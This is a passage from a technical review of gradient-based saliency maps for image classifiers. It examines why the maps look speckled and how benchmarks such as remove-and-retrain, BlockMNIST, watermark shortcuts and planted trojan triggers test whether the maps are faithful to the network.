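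SmoothGrad averages the derivative over noisy copies of the image. If the noise spans many zigzags, about half the copies land on rising pieces and half on falling ones, so the average is ½ · 3 + ½ · (−1) = 1. More generally, the average of the gradients is the gradient of an average:

$$\mathbb E_g\big[\nabla S_c(x+g)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb E_g\big[S_c(x+g)\big]$$

With enough noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad gives the raw gradient of the network's average score on such copies, rather than its score on the original image.

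SmoothGrad is an improvement if the user wants to know the effect of visible changes, for which 1 is a better answer than 3 or −1. But it removes steep local slopes from the map, although they are real features of the network. The zigzag network has the same SmoothGrad map as a network whose score is simply S(x) = x, yet brightening a pixel by 0.01 can raise the zigzag network's score by 0.03, three times as much as in the plain one. Steep local slopes like these make adversarial examples possible, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer.

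The amount of noise SmoothGrad adds is another reason for caution. The faint pattern in the experiment had a standard deviation of 0.01, and if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the noise recommended for SmoothGrad is 10 to 20 times as strong. SmoothGrad would then be averaging maps of visibly speckled images, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that their method might sharpen maps for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

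### ReLUs and max-pooling

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, question whether the dots are noise at all. They argue that the dots reflect sharp changes in the function that the network computes. To measure how speckled a map is, they split it into patterns that repeat slowly or quickly across the image. If $P(\omega)$ is the strength of the patterns with frequency $\omega$, the "expected frequency" is

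$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,P(\omega)\,d\omega$$

and a speckled map has a higher value than a smooth one. They then trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. They did this ten times per setting on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On average, the networks with the sharper bend had raw gradient maps with a higher expected frequency.

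This is good evidence that much of the speckle comes from the network itself. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore call the drop in expected frequency under SmoothGrad and similar methods an "explanation gap" and treat it as a loss of faithfulness. The gap is a useful warning, but it measures only how much fine detail a method has removed. A map that marked the wrong object with speckle as fine as the raw gradient's would have no gap.

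Max-pooling is another source of noise because it sends the whole backward signal to the one unit in each group that had the largest value. If the first of four units had the largest value, a signal of 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), whereas average-pooling would give each unit ¼. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports that the fine-grained part of the gradient increases sharply at each max-pooling step, and that using average-pooling instead clearly reduces this fine-grained part.

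### Pixels that don't help with the answer

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the scattered pixels don't matter to the classification. In a ReLU network, a background pixel has a non-zero gradient only if some of the units it affects are active in every layer. They found many active background units in all the convolutional layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They then outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and blanked out the background activations in random order, a few at a time. On average, the correct class kept the highest score throughout.

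In another experiment, Kim and colleagues put the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels in the upper left corner of every training image. Because the patch never varied, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart. Accuracy on new images fell only slightly, from 74.6% to 73.1%, but the raw gradient inside the patch wasn't zero. They concluded that networks don't filter out irrelevant features, and that this refutes the idea that noisy maps are faithful.

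The first conclusion is convincing, but the second isn't. Suppose a class score is 2x₁ + 5x₂, and pixel 2 (x₂) is 0.3 in every training image. It always adds 1.5 to the score, so it carries no information about the class. Its derivative is still correctly 5, because changing pixel 2 would change the score. Nothing in training pushed the 5 down, since pixel 2 never varied. The map correctly shows how the score depends on each pixel, but it is misleading about which pixels separate the classes. The background experiment has a similar limit, because it tested whether the answer changed, and a pixel can affect the score without changing the answer.

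Kim and colleagues designed RectGrad to remove these dots. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's activation by the backward signal and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold. In their ImageNet examples, only the top 2% of units in each layer passed the signal back. This left the background of the maps almost empty, but Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad, among other methods, is nearly insensitive to the later layers.

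### Thirty networks for the same task

If the dots showed only which pixels matter for a task, two networks that do the task well should have dots in similar places. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, tested this by training 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette. The networks had the same architecture and training images, but they started from different random weights and were trained on the images in different random groupings. Each classified between 87.4% and 89.1% of the validation images correctly.

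For each validation image, the researchers computed the 30 raw gradient maps, their average $\mu$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. They then divided the overall size of the average by the overall size of the variation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59 on average, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what their maps had in common. Thirty unrelated maps would give a ratio of about 0.18, so the maps do share some structure. But if the variation is independent across networks, the maps of any two networks have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25.

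The other methods also varied. SHAP, in the table below, divides the score among the pixels using a rule from game theory.

| Method, on Imagenette | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SmoothGrad makes each map look cleaner, but here it didn't make the networks' maps more alike, except slightly on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did best by far, although part of its lead may come from the ReLU that ends its usual formula. The ReLU removes negative values, so the maps can't cancel out when averaged. Even unrelated maps, with an independent random score between 0 and 1 at each pixel, would give a ratio of about 1.7.

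Woerl and colleagues also investigated what causes the variation. When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random grouping of images during training also matters. On Fashion MNIST, wider networks gave more consistent maps and deeper ones gave less consistent ones, while adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered the ratio sharply. Replacing the ReLUs of a VGG-19 with a smooth alternative made no real difference. Smoother units may therefore reduce the speckle within a map without making maps from different networks more alike.

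Averaging the maps of many networks removes much of the variation but requires training each one. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise it by a factor of about 5.5, from 0.59 to roughly 3.2.

The averaged map is the exact raw gradient of a combined classifier that averages the 30 networks' class scores, but it may not describe any of the individual networks. Suppose one network recognises dogs by pixel 1, with gradient (2, 0), and another by pixel 2, with gradient (0, 2). The average is (1, 1), which suggests that both pixels matter equally, which is false for both networks. At each pixel the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. By this measure half of what we see is noise, although both original maps are exact.

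What counts as noise therefore depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues had in mind a researcher who trains a network on tissue samples to learn which features predict how a tumour will develop. For that researcher, differences between equally good networks are noise, and a single map can be seriously misleading. An average of the networks' maps is more useful, although it still reflects the chosen architecture. An engineer who wants to know why one network made a mistake needs that network's own map, because averaging could remove the peculiarity that caused the mistake.

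### Adding the same function to every class score

The function that turns class scores into probabilities is usually the softmax:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out a consequence. If someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every class score, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

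$$\frac{e^{S_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_i$$

The new network gives every image the same probabilities as the old one. But its raw gradient for class $i$ is $\nabla S_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Take an image with two pixels, both equal to 1, and a classifier with the scores 3x₁ for "cat" and x₁ for "dog". Neither score depends on pixel 2. Now add g(x) = 10x₂ to both:

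| | Original network | After adding 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for cat and dog | 3 and 1 | 13 and 11 |
| Probabilities of cat and dog | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Raw gradient for cat | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
| Raw gradient for dog | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of cat | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

After the change, pixel 2 dominates both raw gradient maps, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Each map still correctly shows how its class score responds to the pixels. But a user normally wants to know why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog", and pixel 2 doesn't affect that choice because increasing it raises both scores equally.

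The last row of the table stays the same because the gradient of a log-probability subtracts what the classes have in common:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla S_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every class's gradient doesn't change the result, because the first term adds it once and the sum, whose probabilities add up to 1, subtracts it once. With two classes, the formula becomes $\nabla\log p_{\text{cat}} = p_{\text{dog}}(\nabla S_{\text{cat}} - \nabla S_{\text{dog}})$, which here is 0.12 · (2, 0). The log-probability gradient also corrects the original map for "dog", which gives pixel 1 a positive value even though brightening that pixel makes "dog" less likely, because it raises the score for "cat" faster than the score for "dog".

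*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. After an alteration of this kind, heat maps based on the class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those based on the probabilities stayed the same. The two kinds of map can also differ in an unaltered network. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes a pixel that has no effect on the probability of a class, although the gradient of the class score at that pixel can be of any size. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a part shared by all the class scores. We can't tell from this argument how large that part is in ordinary networks, or therefore how many of the dots come from it.

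The log-probability also has drawbacks. If the network is 99.9% sure of "cat", the factor $p_{\text{dog}}$ shrinks the map to a thousandth of the difference between the two gradients. Woerl and colleagues used class scores for this reason, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random effects of training can outweigh values this small. They also show that a rapid fluctuation can barely change the loss but greatly change its derivative. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. SmoothGrad would average out this sine wave, but it can't remove 10x₂ from a class score, because that term is linear.

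Raw gradient maps often show the object, which is puzzling if they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class, so the score's gradient points towards more typical images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding a training term that made the score a better measure of typicality gave clearer maps but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. A term that made it a worse measure gave the noisiest maps.

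They also deleted the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how well the network still classified the images. The clearer maps picked out unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradient did, even when the researchers tested the ordinary network. A map from another network can't show the ordinary network's peculiarities, so the clearer maps probably succeeded because of what the two networks share, such as a dependence on the object rather than the background.

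### Networks trained to resist small changes

In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients of the training loss for networks with and without this training, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would consider relevant. The researchers did nothing to clean up the pictures except clip and scale them.

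They explain the difference with a simple model. Each image has one strong feature, which matches the correct class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean shifted only 0.03 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the correct class about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier can therefore do better by averaging the weak features and ignoring the strong one. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the average, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that has to withstand such attacks should use the strong feature, even though it will then be right only 95% of the time.

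The ordinary classifier's gradient is its list of weights, spread over 10,000 features. If some of those features were darker for the correct class and others brighter, the weights would have mixed signs and the map would look like static, even though it was exactly right. This is the best argument for the hypothesis that the scattered pixels matter, although real networks are far more complicated than the model.

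The same example shows why an adversarially trained network's clean map is no clearer a guide to what an ordinary network computes. The robust classifier's map marks the strong feature, which the ordinary classifier doesn't use, so explaining the ordinary classifier's answers with that map would get every feature wrong.

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found that randomized smoothing, an alternative to adversarial training, also produces such gradients. This method makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of an image. But *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the gradients of excessively robust networks look less natural again, and that these networks are less accurate.

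A natural-looking gradient is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) notes that there are countless meaningful ways to make an image look more like a given class, so we can't pick out one correct map by whether it looks meaningful. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) distinguishes how plausible a gradient looks from how faithful it is. It finds that the gradients of adversarially trained networks also do well on quantitative tests, but on CIFAR-10 the networks lose accuracy as their gradients become easier to interpret.

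### Feature-map smoothing and 65 graduate students

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a blurring step inside the network. After the first block of layers, the network blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. SmoothGrad changes only the saliency map, whereas this blurring is part of every prediction, so the resulting saliency maps are exact raw gradients of a new network.

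The researchers trained ordinary, adversarial and smoothed adversarial networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They showed raw gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students didn't know which network each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the network's decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three kinds of map side by side and chose the easiest to understand.

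| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Average rating for sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Average rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Students' choice as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

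Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the pixels each map ranked highest and recording how much the network's output fell. For raw gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.20 for the ordinary network, 0.23 for the adversarially trained one and 0.24 with smoothing. The differences are small, and they may partly reflect how sensitive each network is to missing pixels rather than how good its map is.

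The researchers also altered images slightly, without changing the network's answer, and measured the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores. Adversarial training made this ratio worse. Smoothing reversed some of that effect, but in the main results ordinary networks still had the best ratios on all three datasets, for both the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients.

The students clearly preferred the smoother maps, but the study didn't test whether they understood the networks any better, for example by asking them to predict an answer or find a fault. Some commented that they liked the smoothed maps because they matched the object, which is a judgement of plausibility. The students also gave higher trust ratings to classifications by the adversarially trained networks, which were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. These networks resist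 deliberate attacks much better, but the students couldn't see that in the maps.

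## Saliency maps tested against edge filters and planted cues

The graduate students who preferred smoothed maps were judging how convincing the maps looked. Researchers can avoid that judgement by deleting the pixels a map ranks highest and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. They can also plant a cue in the images, such as a watermark, train a network to rely on it, and check whether the maps highlight the cue. Researchers can run either test on an edge filter too, because its output also ranks pixels.

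### Deleting pixels and retraining

A network may fail on a photograph with missing pixels because it has never seen such a photograph. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar damage and not from lost information.

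Their benchmark, ROAR, is the remove-and-retrain test that Khakzar and colleagues later applied to guided backpropagation. For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the networks should lose. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and by the output of a Sobel filter.

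The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when 90% of the pixels were missing. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs, and Food 101 is a collection of food photographs. The last three rows start from the raw gradient.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.5 | 16.2 |
| Sobel filter | 22.3 | 15.0 |
| Raw gradient | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.9 | 8.9 |
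| Integrated Gradients | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 54.3 | 76.2 |
| VarGrad | 57.4 | 68.9 |

On ImageNet, the loss was 13.2 points for the random ranking, 10.7 for the Sobel filter, 9.9 for the raw gradient, 8.5 for Integrated Gradients and 6.3 for guided backpropagation.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 5 and VarGrad gives 4. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same value wherever the average gradient is small.

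At face value, these results count strongly against the best-known methods, since a filter that uses no information about the network found the important pixels better than they did. Hooker and colleagues write that the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random at every level of deletion, but their figures show that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only the top 10% of pixels were removed. On ImageNet and Food 101, it also did slightly better than the Sobel filter with up to 50% of pixels removed.

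### How a good map can lose to a random one

The poor result comes partly from ranking pixels by signed score, which puts a pixel scoring −5 below one scoring 0.1. Deleting the top 90% then leaves the pixels with the most negative scores, which may well lie on the object. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that only their size counted, all three methods did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result therefore doesn't apply to maps of absolute values, which people often look at.

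The deleted region can also give away the class by its shape. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses the problem with mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ the image after the deletion, then

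$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone, and the third subtracts the part of the mask's information that a network can't recover from the altered image.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats, always on the left, and dogs, always on the right. A perfect map marks the animal, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole. The remaining pixels carry no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The hole's position gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the class, and the hole is visible in the image, so the third term is 0. The retrained network still classifies every image correctly, so the benchmark rates the perfect map as worthless.

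A Sobel mask traces the outlines of whatever is in the photograph, and a saliency map's mask may do something similar, whereas a random mask reveals nothing about the class. This difference could explain part of the random ranking's lead over the Sobel and saliency rankings, though the accuracy figures can't show how much.

Blurry maps have an advantage for a different reason. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can infer a single missing pixel from those around it, but not a whole missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were missing. Grad-CAM did well, and the researchers suspected that its smoothness was helping. When they smoothed the maps of their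 own method, its score rose to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a bias towards blurry maps, both in this benchmark and in a later one called ROAD. This bias probably contributed to the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, according to Hooker and colleagues, tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

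Even without these biases, the benchmark wouldn't measure faithfulness to the original network, because it tests a retrained one. Suppose z is the evidence for a class and n is a change in lighting, with both averaging 0 over the dataset. Pixel 1 has the value 2z + n, pixel 2 has z + n, and pixel 3 has n. A network with the score ½x₁ − ½x₃ gets exactly z, because pixel 3 cancels the lighting. Its raw gradient is (½, 0, −½), which correctly marks pixel 3 as important to this network. Setting pixel 3 to 0 changes the score to z + ½n, and the network starts making mistakes. But a retrained network can switch to x₁ − x₂, which also equals z, without losing accuracy, so the benchmark would count pixel 3 as unimportant.

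The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate their method has the same structure. Each example has 16 numbers that share a source of noise, and only four of them carry information about the label. A linear model fitted to this data can use the other 12 to cancel the noise. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as those 12 numbers were deleted, which Hooker and colleagues regard as a false alarm. They are right if the question is which numbers carry information about the label, but not if it is which numbers the original model depends on. They acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one the map explains.

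### Deleting pixels without retraining

Researchers studying one particular network can skip the retraining, but they must then choose what replaces the deleted pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much this choice matters for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches and uses "attention" weights to determine how much each patch draws on the others. Like Binder and colleagues, they removed the highest-ranked patches first and tracked the network's confidence. They scored each map by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

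The researchers replaced patches with extreme black, extreme white or the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the network's calculation. HiResCAM, in the table below, is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention weights from all layers.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
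|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the best methods are hardly better than random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The black patches were probably so unlike anything in a real scan that they disrupted the network's output wherever they were placed. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support this only weakly for the best methods, since the same two lead in every column and have overlapping confidence intervals. The figures do show that a poorly chosen replacement can make a useful map score little better than a random one.

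The comparison also depends on whether a map explains one class or all of them. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 (lower is better), compared with 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights, which give the same map for every class. This advantage came from explaining a specific class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score rose to 0.475, worse than that of the attention weights.

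A very good score can be misleading too. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for maps that do well in an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Their maps outscored those from every other method, although they were fragmented and noisy. To find out why, Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that had mattered most to the network's answer for the original image, enough to halve its confidence. The maps kept about 80% of their insertion score. The selected pixels were producing the right answer largely through other channels, so they didn't explain how the network had reached that answer for the whole image.

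### A digit and a decoy

When researchers plant the cue themselves, they know which pixels should be bright in the saliency map. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) argues that planted cues also avoid the problem of masks that reveal the class.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a decoy, a square made of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, which is the same for both labels. The networks they trained were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the decoy changed almost none of the answers, so the networks relied on the digit.

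The raw gradient maps of ordinary networks nevertheless marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also marked the decoy in ordinary networks.

Shah and colleagues' explanation is "feature leakage", meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the cue appears in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images that always had the digit on top. The maps then marked the digit and not the decoy. They also found evidence against the marks being left over from the random initial weights. The gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training, and the two were uncorrelated.

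They proved that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. In the version they used for experiments, each image is ten numbers. Nine are 0, and the other is the cue, which is 1 or −1 and matches the label. The cue can be in any of the first five positions but not the last five. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the two labels whose gradient has the same size at all five possible cue positions and is 0 at the other five. The networks they trained behaved the same way.

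Two classifiers for this dataset show what is going on. Classifier A simply adds up the first five numbers. Classifier B ignores small values by applying

$$h(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a - \tfrac12)$$

to each of the five before adding them up. Take an image with the cue 1 in the first position:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raw gradient at the first five positions | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
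| Score after an attacker lowers all five numbers by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.15 |

Both classifiers are always right on ordinary images, but only B's gradient marks the cue alone. B is also the only one that stays right under the attack, so training against such attacks favours it. Shah and colleagues trained a network against attacks of exactly this size, and its gradient stood out at the position of the cue. How adversarial training suppresses leakage in larger networks is still unclear.

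Like the gradient inside Kim and colleagues' fixed patch, classifier A's gradient is correct. It shows where a change would matter, including places where a cue could appear but hasn't. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually read a map as showing what the network relied on in that particular image. A bright decoy seriously misleads people who read the map this way.

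BlockMNIST is artificial, so Shah and colleagues also tested ordinary images with a version of remove-and-retrain. They trained one network on only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the k% with the smallest, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten broad ImageNet classes, the difference was negative when k was below about 40%, meaning the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for telling the classes apart than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive.

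The results for ordinary networks are less uniform. The difference was clearly positive for a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, and about zero on Fashion MNIST. With k at 20%, it was roughly −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11. The raw gradient is therefore a poor guide to the informative pixels in most of these networks, but it doesn't consistently point to the wrong ones. The shape of the retained region may also have helped the networks, but it can't explain a difference at 50%, where the two regions are exact complements and their shapes reveal the same information.

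### A watermark on every cat

Saliency maps often find a simple planted cue. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, describes a network trained to tell cats from dogs, using photographs in which every cat photograph had a watermark in the corner. Without the watermark, the network classified almost every animal as a dog. A second network, trained on photographs without watermarks, recognised cats correctly.

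Google PAIR scored the maps by counting how many of the 0.5% of pixels with the largest squared gradients lay inside a rectangle around the watermark. For the network that had learned the shortcut, most of these pixels were usually inside the rectangle. Its maps generally marked the watermark's corner even in photographs without a watermark, although less clearly. The other network's maps marked eyes, noses and the shape of the body.

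The maps were less helpful when only half the cats in the training photographs had a watermark. The network called many unmarked cats dogs, presumably because the watermark was missing, but very few of the maps for those photographs highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are bad at showing what is absent. It also notes that the network may have misjudged some of those cats for other reasons, in which case a map should leave the corner dark.

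In another example, a network relied on the animal's colour, and its maps marked the face and body. The maps may be right about the location, because that is where the colour is, but a viewer would probably conclude that the network recognises faces. A map of locations cannot show whether a network uses a region's colour or its shape.

### Triggers, edge detectors and blank maps

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared saliency methods with an edge detector. They altered a small share of the training images to implant "trojans", hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong label when an image contains a certain trigger. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made their ResNet-50 label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a strawberry on a photograph of a red wolf made it choose "goose" 92% of the time. Each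 trigger was a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 8% of the area. They blurred the patches' borders so that the network wouldn't learn to respond to a sharp edge.

They applied 16 methods to 100 images with triggers, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same trojans. The correct map was 1 inside the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and the methods' scores ranged from −1 to 1. They first measured the L1 distance, the average absolute difference between a map $m$ and the correct map $t$ over all $n$ pixels:

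$$L_1 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - t_i|$$

A lower distance is better, and most methods usually scored better than the edge detector. But every method except occlusion almost always scored worse than a blank map, which is 0 everywhere. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

A blank map is hard to beat when the trigger is small. Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the trigger covers only the first:

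| Map | First pixel | Other nine pixels | L1 distance | Correlation with the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | all 0 | 0.10 | undefined |
| Trigger on a faint background | 1 | all 0.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| A faint mark in the wrong place | 0 | one 0.3, the rest 0 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Edges of everything | 1 | three 1, the rest 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The blank map is wrong about only one pixel. The map in the second row shows the trigger perfectly clearly, but its nine small errors add up to more than the blank map's single large one. It even loses to the map in the third row, which marks the wrong pixel. In general, if a share $s$ of the image is trigger, the average score inside it is $a$ (with no score below 0), and the average absolute score outside is $b$, a map beats the blank one only if

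$$b < \frac{s}{1-s}\,a$$

For a 64 by 64 pixel trigger in a 224 by 224 image, the trigger has to be more than 11 times as bright as the rest of the map to pass the test. Almost any speckled map will fail, however well it shows the trigger. The L1 distance also penalizes an edge detector for being bright in many places, so another map may score better only because it is darker.

In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues used the ordinary correlation between each map and the correct one, which doesn't depend on a map's overall brightness. A blank map has no variation, so it has no correlation and drops out of the comparison. With this measure, occlusion was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The raw gradient and four methods based on altering the image did better than the edge detector on average, but only modestly. Integrated Gradients, gradient times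 input and guided backpropagation did not beat it on average.

Correlation has its own bias, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. If a trigger covers two pixels and a map gives them 1 and −1, with 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0 even though the map marks exactly those pixels. The map counted as correct is also a solid square, which favours methods like occlusion that work in blocks. A network may recognise the smiley by its eyes and mouth alone, and a map that marked only those would score lower even though it showed what the network used.

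Casper and colleagues are cautious about what failure in their benchmark proves, partly because they used few triggers. But they also note that networks learn implanted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. The test also assumes that someone already has images containing the trigger, which makes the task easier than ordinary debugging. And a program that computes a correlation is given the cue's location, so its result doesn't measure whether people can spot an unknown cue in a map.

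### What the comparisons show about edges

An edge filter is a weak baseline. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels, even a random ranking of pixels did better than the Sobel filter on all three datasets. A method that only just beats an edge filter at finding a trigger may still be of little practical use.

A benchmark that scores maps against a planted trigger also can't show that a saliency map has copied the image's edges, even if the map scores no better than an edge filter. Two maps can get the same score while marking different pixels. Suppose the trigger covers pixels 1 and 2 of ten. One map marks pixels 1 and 3, and another marks pixels 2 and 4. Each map has a correlation of 0.375 with the correct map, but they have a correlation of −0.25 with each other.

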